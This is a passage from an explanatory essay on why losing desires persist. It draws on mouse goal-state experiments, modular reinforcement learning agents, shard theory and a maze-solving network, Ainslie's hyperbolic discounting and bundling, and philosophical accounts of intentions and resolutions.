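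In 22 sessions with 15 mice, Richman and colleagues found that hungry and thirsty mice made the same choice many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When hunger and thirst were roughly equal, the mice repeated their last choice more than 90 per cent of the time. They did not satisfy one need completely before turning to the other, relieve the greater need until the two were equal and then alternate regularly, or choose at random.

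The lengths of these bouts fit a rule in which a mouse has a 6.1 per cent chance of switching at each choice (95 per cent confidence interval 5.0 to 7.4), so the average bout is about 16 choices long. Under this rule, a mouse that has eaten fifteen times in a row is no more likely to switch than one that has eaten twice.

This counts against the equations of *The Dynamics of Action*, at least for these mice. If acting on a want weakens it while the competing want grows, a switch should become more likely the longer a bout lasts. A long bout of eating should also make the mice thirstier and lead to a long bout of drinking, but the amount they ate in one bout had no relation to the amount they drank in the next.

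The thirstier a mouse was relative to its hunger, the more often it chose water. However, between the two extremes of relative need, the chance of repeating the last choice changed by only about 15 percentage points, and the last choice predicted the next one better than the needs did. This comparison may understate the influence of the needs, because Richman and colleagues measured a mouse's thirst at any moment by how much water it drank in the rest of the session. A mouse that stopped early for a reason other than quenched thirst would count as less thirsty than it was throughout. A blood measurement might have predicted the choices better.

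Bouts also appeared in mice that were free to move. These mice had to press a lever on one side of a chamber and collect the reward on the other, so repeating a choice meant running back and forth across the chamber. They were therefore not just staying at the nearest spout.

### A goal already in place before the choice

In seven of the mice, Richman and colleagues recorded from many hundreds of neurons at once, using four probes that passed through regions including the frontal cortex, striatum, hypothalamus and midbrain. They analysed activity in the second before each odour, when the mouse could not know which odour was coming or when. About 20 per cent of the neurons already carried information about whether the mouse would choose food or water, and the activity of all the recorded neurons together predicted the choice with high accuracy.

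This activity is unlikely to have been just a trace of the last thing the mouse tasted. It predicted the mouse's choice about as well after a trial with no reward as after a trial with one. The predictions also got worse just before a switch, although the mouse had tasted the same thing as before any other trial in the bout. The mouse's small movements predicted its choice too, but less well than the neurons did.

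Richman and colleagues call this pattern of activity an internal goal state. In their view, the donkey has already decided before anyone offers it a choice, and may change its mind if it has to wait. No single region seemed to control the switches between goals, although the probes sampled only a small part of the brain.

They then used light to activate neurons that normally respond to a lack of water, for ten seconds at a time. Mice that were hungry but not thirsty sometimes switched from food to water and sometimes kept eating. When they switched, they could keep choosing water for at least ten seconds after the light went off. In another test, the spouts and odours were absent during the stimulation. Brain activity still moved, on average, towards the pattern that precedes drinking and subsided slowly afterwards, so artificial thirst could shift the goal even without water available.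 Each of these tests used only two mice, although the researchers repeated the stimulation more than 60 times in each.

### Noise on a surface with hollows

To explain both the bouts and the switches, Richman and colleagues proposed a model that resembles a ball on an uneven surface. The surface has one hollow for food, one for water and one for everything else. The ball's position stands for the goal state. It tends to roll downhill, but random jolts keep knocking it about:

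- change in position = −g∇U dt + n√dt × (a random draw)

Here U is the height of the surface, ∇U is its slope and dt is a short time interval. The number g sets how strongly the slope pulls, and n sets the size of the jolts. If a reward becomes available while the ball is in the food region, the mouse eats. Eating reduces hunger, which makes the food hollow shallower. Once both needs are low, the ball tends to end up in the third hollow and the mouse stops responding.

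After most jolts the ball rolls back to where it was, so the mouse makes the same choice again. Occasionally a run of jolts carries the ball over the ridge between the hollows, and the mouse switches. The crossing rate ω is roughly proportional to e^(−h/n²), where h is the height of the ridge above the bottom of the hollow, scaled by g. Raising h/n² from 2 to 3 therefore makes bouts about 2.7 times as long.

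When hunger and thirst are equal, the ball is as likely to cross in one direction as in the other. The chance that it has changed sides after a time t is then

- ½(1 − e^(−2ωt))

If that chance is 6 per cent after one interval, it is about 11 per cent after two and 20 per cent after four. It never exceeds 50 per cent, because the ball can also cross back. So a mouse that waits longer should switch more often, even if its needs stay the same. The mice did switch more often when trials with the no-reward odour happened to lengthen the wait. The model's curve accounts for about 41 per cent of the variation in that result.

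The model does not predict how long bouts should be, because Richman and colleagues set g, n and a third number, which scales hunger and thirst against other needs, by fitting the model to the mice's choices. The simulated mouse would switch constantly with much more noise and never with much less. The recordings provide better evidence, because the model reproduced the loss of predictability just before a switch despite being fitted only to choices. The match with the light experiments is weaker evidence, because they multiplied g by a further 3.3 to improve it. They also found that a model in which an outside push forces each switch fitted the neural data less well, but they acknowledge that the two models are harder to tell apart if the push is noisy too.

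In this model, the mouse's goal and its thirst both carry over from one choice to the next, but thirst lasts much longer. The goal lasts for a bout, which explains why the mouse keeps pursuing the same thing for a few minutes. In the simulations, thirst typically starts near 1 and each drink reduces it by 0.006, so a bout of 16 drinks removes about a tenth of it. Most bouts therefore end well before the mouse has had enough.

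In the model, thirst also persists while the mouse eats, because the equation for thirst keeps it constant until the mouse drinks. Unlike the same assumption in *The Dynamics of Action*, this one has an explanation outside the theory, since a mouse that is short of water stays short until it drinks. Nobody has identified a comparable shortage that would sustain Bob's concern for animals during Christmas dinner.

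Competition between desires explains less of a mouse's persistence than either its goal state or the state of its body. A mouse that was hungry but had drunk enough mostly kept choosing food, even though it had little thirst to compete with its hunger. A second need gives the mouse another goal to switch to.

### One learner or four

Computer programs allow a cleaner test of the effects of competition, because a programmer can give the same needs to a divided agent and an undivided one. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) did this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it a numerical reward.

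The program moved around a grid with a different resource near each corner. It had four internal variables, comparable to levels of water or sugar in the body. Each started at 0.5 and had a set point of 5. Standing near a resource raised the matching variable, and all four fell by 0.004 at every step. The program's view of the grid was limited to the squares around it, and it had 30,000 steps to learn to keep all four variables near 5.

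The undivided version was a single deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much future reward each action will bring. Its reward was the amount by which an action reduced its total drive, D:

- D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

Each d is the distance of one variable from its set point. If only one variable is off, D is d². Reducing d from 4 to 3 then earns 16 − 9 = 7, while reducing it from 1 to 0 earns 1. The program therefore gains most by attending to a need it has neglected, for the same reason that Bob's square-root utility function led him to donate.

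The divided version had four smaller networks, which together had about as many adjustable numbers as the single network. Each received information about the surroundings and all four variables, but was rewarded only for its own variable. The program added up the four networks' estimates for each direction and chose the direction with the highest total. Suppose only the food and water networks' estimates differ between left and right. The food network values going left at 5 and right at 1, while the water network values left at 2 and right at 4. These add up to 7 for left and 5 for right, so the program goes left.

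That choice overrides the water network, but the network still learns from where the program ends up. Dulberg and colleagues think this explains their main result, that the four networks did as well as the best single ones with almost no random exploration at the start. Learning programs usually have to take some actions at random, or they may never discover anything better than the first behavior they learn, and the single network did better with a longer period of this exploration. The four networks presumably needed so little because each kept steering the program to places the others would not have taken it.

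Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth variable at 20 halfway through another run, so that no action could change it. The divided program kept the other three variables near their set points, while the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

The formula for D suggests that this failure had little to do with using a single network. Suppose another variable is 2 away from its set point and the program brings it to 1 away. This normally earns a reward of 3. With the fourth variable stuck 15 away from its set point, the same improvement takes D from √50,641 to √50,626 and earns about 0.03. The single network therefore received about a ninetieth of its usual reward for meeting the needs it could still affect. A single network rewarded for reducing the sum of the four squared distances would still have earned 3. The comparison therefore tests one way of combining needs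 as well as the division into parts.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a later paper from the same project, reports similar advantages in a wider range of changing environments. It also finds that divided programs coped better as the number of needs increased. It attributes these results partly to the built-in exploration and partly to more efficient internal representations.

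Having several learners may help even when they don't have different needs. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) describes an established method in which several value estimates learn from different samples of the program's experience. According to the paper, this reduces interference between old and new tasks. Some of the benefit Dulberg and colleagues found could therefore come from having several learners rather than from their different needs.

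The losing want persists in both versions because the simulated body drains at a fixed rate and has the same set points in each. A variable left alone at 5 falls to 4 in 250 steps, which gives either program a reason to go back to the resource it left. Dividing the learner changed how well it met its needs but played no part in making those needs persist.

These experiments provide less evidence about persistence, because Dulberg and colleagues measured how far the variables strayed from their set points, not how long a program stayed with one need. The program also had nothing like the mice's goal state, and it added up its estimates afresh at every step.

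The fixed variable does suggest how learning could remove a want's influence while the need behind it remained as great as ever. Once no action earned the fourth network any reward, further learning should have pushed its estimates for all four directions towards zero. The network would then have had no effect on which direction had the highest total. *The Dynamics of Action* has no such mechanism, which is why its theory doesn't easily explain someone who gave up alcohol thirty years ago.

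### Wants that training leaves behind

Dulberg and colleagues chose in advance how many drives their program would have. In 2022 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed that a learner can acquire several wants without anyone designing them. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the research centre where Turner worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. Seeing the smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. With repetition the person acquires a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar situations.

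Pope and Turner meant the theory to apply to both people and artificial learners. *Shard Theory: An Overview* describes the theory's aim as explaining how a learner's values depend on the pattern of rewards that shaped it.

On this view, a want that loses out could survive because the agent learns nothing from the choice that would weaken it. Someone who works late instead of seeing a friend still has the habits of thought that friendship rewarded, and these become active again when the friend calls. The view also implies that the want should fade if acting on it repeatedly brings no reward.

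ErisApprentice (2024) objected in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* that shard theory leaves out "top-down" influences on learning. Psychologists and neuroscientists have found that these influences can make what a person learns to value depend less on the particular situation. If so, a person's general ideas about what matters might sustain or suppress a want across situations where no local reward has done so.

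In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for such wants in a network that an earlier team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

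Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. They could predict where it would go with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances, such as that between the fork and the cheese. Straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for walking distance. They concluded that the sight of nearby cheese activated one of several goals.

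The behaviour alone does not require several goals, because one fixed formula that weighed the attraction of the cheese against its distance could produce the same choices. Changing the inside of the network provides better evidence. The network has 128 grids of numbers about halfway through it, and Mini and colleagues identified 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced these 11 grids with ones from a maze that had its cheese elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes. When the replacement grids came from a maze with its cheese in the same place, the move changed in 11 per cent.

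They could also often steer the network towards a chosen place in the maze, past the real cheese, by changing one number out of 32,768. They did this by setting the matching point in one of the 11 grids to a high value. This worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top right, and even changing all 11 grids steered the network less well than moving the cheese. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

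In a further test, they recorded how the network's activity differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activity made the network less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar adjustment for the corner could strengthen the corner's pull but not weaken it. When they weakened the pull of the cheese and strengthened that of the corner together, both changes took effect without interfering with each other.

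This suggests the network handles the cheese and the corner at least partly separately. It is less clear that the adjustments act on wants. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. That may leave a want unchanged, just as someone who walks past a cake without seeing it may still want cake as much as before.

The network also differs from the mice in that its internal activity depends only on the current picture of the maze, which shows the walls, the cheese and its own position. It has no goal state that could outlast a change in the picture. If it keeps heading for the cheese, one reason may be that it tends to go for cheese that is close, and each step brings the cheese closer. Its progress would then sustain the pursuit, as the goal state does in a mouse. Mini and colleagues did not test this directly,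 because they compared different mazes rather than successive steps through one maze.

Only the connection strengths left by training last inside the network. They stayed fixed throughout the study, so the network had to respond to the corner in the same way in the last maze as in the first, however many times it had gone for the cheese in between. Shard theory predicts that the corner's pull would weaken if training continued in mazes where going there earned nothing. The pull of the cheese was more fragile because it depended on cheese being in the picture. In the mice, ten seconds of artificial thirst moved the goal towards water even when there was no water to see.

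## Ainslie's bargaining between short-range and long-range interests

In *Picoeconomics* (1992) and *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the American psychiatrist George Ainslie traces wants to the rewards they have brought, as shard theory does. He uses "interest" to mean a pattern of wanting that forms around a particular reward, and holds that an interest lasts because it sometimes obtains that reward. A man can keep both an interest in drinking and an interest in staying sober because he sometimes drinks and sometimes has a clear-headed evening.

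Two incompatible interests can therefore both last only if each wins some of the time. A review of the second book, *Breakdown of Will*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of the writer John Cheever, who would plan in the morning to work in the evening, but in the afternoon would prefer to drink. By then the drink was closer, and Ainslie argues that this is enough to reverse a preference, even if Cheever had learned nothing new.

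### How a ranking reverses

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. Ainslie proposed that the value falls along a hyperbola, a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens out. The usual formula comes from the psychologist James Mazur:

- V = A/(1 + kD)

Here V is the present value of the reward, A is its size, D is the delay and k sets how steeply the person discounts. Suppose k is 1 per day, and the person can choose between a reward of 50 units and one of 100 units that arrives 1.5 days later.

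| Time until the smaller reward | Value of the 50 units | Value of the 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 1 day | 25 | 28.6 |
| Half a day | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| None | 50 | 40 |

The man prefers the larger reward until half a day before the smaller one is due, and then he prefers the smaller. Over the five days, the smaller reward's value rises sixfold, while the larger one's only triples because he still has to wait for it.

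Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, does not allow this. It assumes that a reward loses the same proportion of its value for each day of delay. If a reward keeps a fraction r of its value per day, the larger reward is worth 2 × r^1.5 times as much as the smaller one, however far off the two are. If rewards lose 30 per cent a day, this ratio is 1.17, and the man prefers the larger reward at every distance. If they lose 40 per cent, it is 0.93, and he always prefers the smaller. One interest would win every time, and the other would never obtain the reward that keeps it going.

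This is how Ainslie explains why both interests survive, but the explanation needs more than the curve. If the man is free to choose again at the last moment, he will take the 50 units every time, so preferring the larger reward five days ahead gains him nothing. His long-range interest gets its reward only if he can commit himself in advance, for example by taking Antabuse, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. *Do People Bundle Sequences of Choices?* (Ainslie, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) reports that Ainslie found similar behavior in pigeons in 1974. When both rewards were still some way off, the pigeons were more likely to choose the larger if doing so kept them from facing the smaller one at close range.

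The account also doesn't require separate parts with their own values. One formula with a constant k produces both the morning's preference and the afternoon's, including the predictable reversal between them. "Interest" names whatever the formula ranks highest at a given distance in time.

### Bundles and personal rules

Ainslie noticed that someone with the same discount curve can still choose the larger rewards by deciding several choices together, which he calls bundling. Suppose the man faces four such choices, five days apart, and has to decide all of them when the first smaller reward is available. The four smaller rewards are then worth 50 + 8.3 + 4.5 + 3.1 = 66.0, and the four larger ones are worth 40 + 13.3 + 8 + 5.7 = 67.0. He therefore takes the larger rewards, although he would have taken the smaller one if he had decided only about today. With only three choices, the totals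 would be 62.9 and 61.3, and he would take the smaller rewards. Bundling makes no difference to someone who discounts exponentially, because the ratio between the values of the two rewards is the same in every pair and therefore in the totals.

A man who resolves not to drink on weekdays still decides each evening whether to drink, since usually nobody forces him to settle several evenings at once. In Ainslie's account, such a personal rule works because the man takes what he does today as evidence of what he will do later. Ainslie and colleagues describe someone deciding whether to go jogging in the wind and rain or stay in bed. If she considers only that hour, she prefers to stay in bed. But staying in bed would make it harder for her to believe that she jogs whatever the weather, and so make her less confident that she will be fit next year. Ainslie first called such arrangements "private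 side bets", as he recalls in his *Annotated Bibliography*, because the person stakes his expectation of future self-control against each new impulse.

The bargaining is between the same person at different times. These are the values, at the moment of the first choice, of the four ways the example could turn out:

| | Larger rewards on the three later occasions | Smaller rewards on the three later occasions |
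|---|---|---|
| Larger reward today | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| Smaller reward today | 77.0 | 66.0 |

The man would most like to give in today and resist from then on. But he will feel the same way on the next occasion, and if he gives in every time, he ends up with 66.0 instead of 67.0. Game theorists call this pattern of values a prisoner's dilemma. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and each expects the other to retaliate. The man cannot retaliate against his earlier self, but he can lose faith in the rule, which has much the same effect.

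He loses 10 by resisting today, but gains 11.0 in later rewards if his later choices are sure to follow today's. Let x be the amount by which he believes resisting today raises his chance of resisting on each later occasion. He resists if 11.0x is more than 10, so x has to exceed about 0.91. With ten choices in the series, the possible gain rises to 19.7, and x has to exceed only about 0.51.

Suppose he always looks three choices ahead, has kept his rule for a year and puts x at 0.95. Resisting then gains him 10.5, which is just enough. One evening he drinks anyway. His tastes and his k stay the same, but he now doubts that another good day would prove much, and x falls to 0.5. Resisting gains him only 5.5, so he gives in again, which gives him another reason to doubt himself.

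In this model, how steadily a person pursues a goal depends on an expectation about their own conduct that carries over from one choice to the next. The model does not predict which expectation a person will have. Someone who expects to resist temptation has a reason to resist, and someone who expects to give in has little reason not to, so two people with identical tastes and discount rates can settle into opposite habits because one of them lapsed early on. Some philosophers object that a forecast of one's own conduct cannot function as an intention.

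The arithmetic also explains why exceptions matter. If the man can persuade himself that today does not count, he can have the 77.0. A jogger can stay in bed on her birthday without harming her rule, because birthdays are rare and she cannot declare one at will. Staying in bed because she thinks "to hell with being virtuous" would harm it, since she could think that on any morning.

Ainslie's account explains the man who gave up alcohol thirty years ago and passes a bar every day better than *The Dynamics of Action* does. He can keep his rule for as long as he believes that one drink would destroy it. And if drinking sustains an interest in drinking, thirty years without it should have weakened that interest, and he may hardly need the rule by now.

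### Planners, doers and the cost of temptation

Several economists have described the same struggle in other terms. Thomas Schelling, who had given up smoking after several false starts, wrote about "self-command" as a contest of strategy. Ainslie and colleagues illustrate this idea with smokers who destroy their cigarettes and then go out to buy more, and with a smoker who promises to pay her friends a fine if they catch her smoking and then arranges solitary trips out of town. Schelling suggested that most addicts succeed only after a series of failures because they have to learn which rules have loopholes. A lapse can therefore be useful if the person treats it as a fault in the rule and writes a better one.

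Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin (1981) divided the person into a planner, who cares about the person's whole life, and a series of doers, each of whom cares only about the present. The planner can change what the doers find rewarding or limit what they can do, for example by putting money where they cannot easily spend it. The planner's concern for the future lasts because Thaler and Shefrin define the planner that way, while the impulse to spend lasts because each new doer is as short-sighted as the one before.

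Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) modeled temptation without dividing the agent. Their agent ranks menus, which are sets of options available later, and a tempting option can make a menu worse for the agent. They assign each option a number *u* for how good it is apart from temptation and a number *v* for how tempting it is.

- value of a menu = (highest *u* + *v* on the menu) − (highest *v* on the menu)

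The agent chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. Suppose tea has a *u* of 10 and a *v* of 0, while whisky has a *u* of 4 and a *v* of 5. With both in the house, tea scores 10 and whisky 9, so he drinks tea. But the evening is worth only 10 − 5 = 5 to him, because resisting the whisky subtracts its *v* of 5. With only tea in the house, the evening would be worth 10. He would therefore pay to keep whisky out of the house, even though he would not drink it.

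The formula gives a precise account of how a want can lose and still affect the agent. The whisky lowers the agent's utility by 5 every evening it is in the cupboard, however often he has refused it. But that is because *v* is fixed, so Gul and Pesendorfer assume that the losing want survives. Their agent also ranks menus the same way throughout, and he can regret having whisky in the house even though none of his preferences have changed.

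Ainslie explains more than either of these models because he derives the conflict from the shape of one curve. His account would also be weakened more than theirs if the curve turned out to have a different shape.

### Pigeons, students and reversals

Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, gave six hungry pigeons two keys to peck. One key gave 2 seconds of access to food after a delay, and the other gave 4 seconds after a delay 4 seconds longer. Every trial lasted a minute regardless of the bird's choice, so choosing the smaller reward did not bring the next trial sooner. When the shorter delay was a hundredth of a second, all six birds preferred the smaller reward. As Ainslie and Herrnstein lengthened both delays, all six switched to the larger reward before the shorter delay reached 8 seconds.

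When the delays returned to their starting values, four of the birds switched back. The other two kept choosing the larger reward on every trial. The hyperbolic formula cannot explain their choices, because it depends only on the sizes and delays of the rewards, which were the same as at the start. The experiment ran for 320 sessions over 11 months, and the two birds may simply have formed a habit.

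People also reverse their preferences. In Kirby and Herrnstein's *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (1995), 34 of 36 people switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as both came closer. Ainslie notes that people did not reverse when experimenters paid them small sums within a single session, but regularly do when the delays run to weeks or years, or when the reward is relief from a loud noise. In *Discounting of delayed rewards*, Myerson and Green (1995) found that hyperbola-like curves described individual young adults' choices between hypothetical sums of money better than exponential curves did.

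None of this establishes that the curve is a hyperbola, because other discounting rules also allow reversals. Many studies have found that people discount small sums faster than large ones. Suppose that the 50 units in the earlier example lose half their value per day of delay and the 100 units lose 40 per cent. Five days before the choice, they are worth 1.6 and 3.6, and at the moment of choice they are worth 50 and 46.5. The ranking reverses even though each reward is discounted exponentially.

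Economists often use a "quasi-hyperbolic" rule, in which any delay reduces a reward's value by a fixed proportion and any further decline is exponential. If the fixed reduction is 60 per cent and there is no further decline, rewards of 50 and 100 are worth 20 and 40 while both are delayed, and 50 and 40 once the smaller one is available immediately. In another model, people discount exponentially but misjudge how long the delays are.

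Which of these is right matters little for explaining why both wants survive, since each lets either interest win depending on how far off the rewards are. They differ on when the preference reverses, which the hyperbolic formula has predicted poorly. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* (Glautier et al., 2022) describes a 2010 experiment in which Kable and Glimcher added 60 days to both delays. In the choices where the formula predicted a switch, most people did not switch, and those who did were as likely to switch in the opposite direction as in the predicted one.

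Glautier and colleagues then tried to predict reversals for each person separately. They asked each participant 160 questions about hypothetical money, which gave them one discount rate for £820 and another for £1,000. From these rates they calculated delays at which that participant should prefer the £1,000 when both sums were delayed, but the £820 when it was available immediately. They did this for both the hyperbolic rule and an exponential rule with two rates. Very few of the 107 people in the analysis reversed their preference at the delays calculated from either rule, and most chose the £820 both times.

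This is weaker evidence against reversals than it seems. When the delay to the £1,000 was much shorter, most people took the £1,000 both times, so reversals may occur at delays in between, with the formulas wrong only about which delays. The delays in the test averaged 54.4 months, against 4.3 months in the questions that supplied the discount rates, so the predictions relied on a long extrapolation. Glautier and colleagues also left out 84 people who did not discount the smaller sum faster under the exponential rule, because that rule predicts no reversal for them.

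The comparison between the two rules was mixed. The exponential rule predicted the later choices better for only 32 of the 107 people. But when Glautier and colleagues fitted several models to all the choices together, an exponential rule with a single rate was clearly the best, even though the corresponding hyperbolic rule fitted best for slightly more individuals (42 against 36). An exponential rule with a single rate allows no reversals, so Ainslie's explanation would not apply to anyone it correctly described.

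### Whether people bundle their own choices

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested bundling on eight rats. They determined how much immediate sugar solution a rat liked as much as a fixed, delayed amount. A lever press brought the chosen reward once in one condition and three times in a row in the other. The rats tolerated delay better when each choice brought three rewards.

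Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, offered 252 online participants hypothetical choices between $500 now and $1,000 later, and adjusted the delay until each participant found the two about equally attractive. Some of the choices split both sums into 3 or 9 equal instalments. People would wait an average of 266 days for the larger sum as a single payment, 443 days for each of 3 instalments, and 715 days for each of 9. The total on offer was the same in each case, so larger amounts of money do not explain the longer waits.

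On average, these results were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts when the values of the instalments are added up, although individuals varied a great deal. The 2022 paper *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* calls the bundling effect a prediction unique to hyperbolic as opposed to exponential discounting. But other rules predict it too, because any rule that makes people prefer the larger reward at a distance gives that reward an advantage when distant choices count towards the total. Under the quasi-hyperbolic rule above, for example, when two choices are decided together, the smaller rewards are worth 70 and the larger ones 80.

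Stein and Madden also tied the instalments together themselves, whereas someone following a personal rule has to do the tying himself and can break the rule next week. Earlier studies by Kirby and Guastello (2001) and by Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues (2010) came closer to that situation. As *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* (2019) describes them, some participants made a series of separate choices over several weeks. Others made the same choices after the experimenters suggested that their first choice would usually predict the rest. A third group had to make one choice for the whole series. People who heard the suggestion discounted less than those who did not, and people who had to choose for the whole series discounted least.

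The suggestion matters most because it left people free to choose and changed only what they believed about their later choices. Hofmeyr and colleagues found that it significantly affected cigarette smokers' choices between sums of money. Kirby and Guastello found a significant effect for food, but their result for money fell short of significance, as Stein and Madden note.

Ainslie and colleagues later judged that because of flaws in method, neither study, including the one Ainslie co-wrote, could be said to have observed bundling in people. In their own experiment, 230 students chose between a sum of real money on an earlier date and a larger sum 28 days later. Some made each choice separately, some could choose freely within sets of two or three, and some had to choose the same way throughout a set. The analysis allowed for diminishing returns from money, which can make people look more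 impatient than they are. Ainslie and colleagues report strong support for the view that people bundled their choices when the conditions let them.

That is the best evidence so far that bundling affects what people do with money they will actually receive, but the theory goes further than this evidence. In *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie wrote that the hypothesis had gone "beyond both documented fact and common sense", and that if people intend things by bundling their choices, they have been remarkably slow to notice. The students in the later experiment made all their decisions in one sitting, as did Stein and Madden's participants, so nobody in either study could break a rule one day and see how that affected their choices the next.

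## Commitment as a rival explanation of persistence

In Ainslie's account, a man keeps his rule against drinking because he believes that one drink would lead to others. Several philosophers think the reason may simply be that he decided not to drink and the decision is still in force. On their view, people pursue a goal steadily because of an intention, a state distinct from any want, which can keep them on course while the relative strength of their wants changes.

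### Plans and the cost of thinking again

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out this view, known as planning theory, in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to visit her sister on Friday. She may still want to stay at home, but she now treats the visit as settled. Her intention raises further questions, such as which train to take, and rules out accepting a dinner invitation for Friday. It also lets her sister buy food for two and lets the woman book a ticket on Tuesday without reconsidering whether to go.

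None of this would work if she reconsidered every time something else appealed to her. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people with limited time and attention need intentions that resist reconsideration. This resistance is often habitual, and the woman doesn't decide against reconsidering because it never occurs to her.

Bratman judges such habits mainly by their results over many cases. Suppose that rethinking the visit would take the woman 1 unit of effort, and that one time in twenty she would find a plan that was better by 10 units. The average benefit of rethinking would be 0.5, which is less than the effort, so she does better to leave the plan alone. If she hears of a rail strike that raises the chance of finding a better plan to one in four, the average benefit is 2.5 and she should think again. A good habit leads her to reconsider after news of that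 kind and to ignore most other things, although she will occasionally miss a better plan.

This reason for steadiness depends neither on wants that build up nor on forecasts of one's own conduct. But it explains only why stable intentions are useful, not what keeps them stable. Minsky's argument that long plans require slow-changing parts had the same gap. In Bratman's account, the decision and a habit of not reconsidering it both carry over from Monday to Friday, and the habit still needs an explanation.

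The habit also doesn't help someone who does think again. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) considers a person whose policy is to have one glass of wine at dinner, because a second spoils the evening's work. In the middle of dinner she values two glasses above one, just this once, although she still prefers a pattern of one-glass dinners to a pattern of two-glass ones. Bratman asks whether she should keep to the policy.

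According to Bratman, the policy puts a burden of proof on any challenge to it, but it is not a further reason for stopping at one glass. She adopted it because of how she values such evenings, so treating the policy as another reason would count the same considerations twice. A clear preference for something else normally meets that burden, and sticking to the plan anyway would be "policy worship". The second glass is an exception because she knows she would regret drinking it and would be glad to have refused it. Someone who plans her life usually identifies with how she will see things later, so the expected regret can discredit her present ranking.

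That account describes when a person should keep to a policy, but people do not always do what they should. Hinchman (2017) finds even the normative part puzzling, since it is hard to see why an earlier decision should govern someone who would abandon it if she deliberated again. He argues that someone who intends to act expects to be "swept along" later by a story about herself in which she follows through. If he is right, her way of understanding herself has to persist along with the decision.

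### Resolutions

The philosopher Richard Holton uses the word "resolutions" for the minority of intentions that people make with temptation in mind. For example, a man may want above all, in the afternoon, to work that evening, but know that by evening he will want something else more. He decides now to protect his present judgement from the wants he expects to have. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (2003), Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably giving up a resolution because of the desires it was meant to defeat.

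On this definition, someone who thinks he ought to give up meat but has never intended to is inconsistent but not weak-willed. He is weak-willed if he has repeatedly vowed to stop and keeps giving in to steak. Giving up a resolution must also be unreasonable to count as weakness of will. A man who resolves to go two days without water just to see what it feels like, and becomes desperately thirsty after one, would be stubborn to continue.

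Holton thinks that people keep resolutions mainly by refusing to reconsider them, and that this takes effort. A smoker who is trying to stop cannot avoid all thought of cigarettes, since he has to notice when he is about to light one. He can remind himself of the resolution and even of his reasons for it. But if he suspends the resolution to see whether it still makes sense, he risks giving in to the desire it was holding back.

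Some of the evidence comes from Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. Each child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult returned and get two. Children who could see either reward were much worse at waiting than those who could see neither. The children who succeeded distracted themselves by singing or covering their eyes, and one took a nap. Holton suggests that seeing the cookies made the children reconsider whether to wait.

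It could also have made them want a cookie more, as the equations of *The Dynamics of Action* would predict. A finding by Karniol and Miller, which Holton also cites, is harder to explain that way. Thinking about the benefits of holding out made people more likely to give in when the two rewards were roughly equal in value. If attention simply strengthened a want, dwelling on the later reward should have helped them hold out. It did seem to help when the later reward was much larger, so the relative strength of the wants mattered too.

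Holton goes further and proposes that willpower is a separate faculty that tires with use, like a muscle. Experimental support for this has since weakened. Martin Hagger led 23 laboratories in a 2016 replication of a standard test of whether self-control declines with use, and they found an effect close to zero. Resolutions could still exist without such a faculty, but something else would then have to explain why some people keep them and others do not.

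In his later book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Holton treats a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to abandon the first when tempted. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. A third intention to protect the second would have the same weakness. The same regress arises when a theorist explains a lasting want by a sub-agent with the same lasting want.

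### A goal defined by when the agent drops it

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), turned Bratman's ideas into a logic that can serve as a specification for artificial agents. Its central notion is the persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p* if it has the goal that *p* will be true later, believes that *p* is not true now, and will not drop the goal before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* never will be:

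- P-GOAL(*x*, *p*) = GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*) ∧ BEL(*x*, ¬*p*) ∧ BEFORE[BEL(*x*, *p*) ∨ BEL(*x*, □¬*p*), ¬GOAL(*x*, LATER *p*)]

GOAL marks what the agent has as a goal, and BEL marks what it believes. ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not", and □¬*p* means that *p* will never be true. BEFORE[*a*, *b*] means that *b* comes about only if *a* has come about first.

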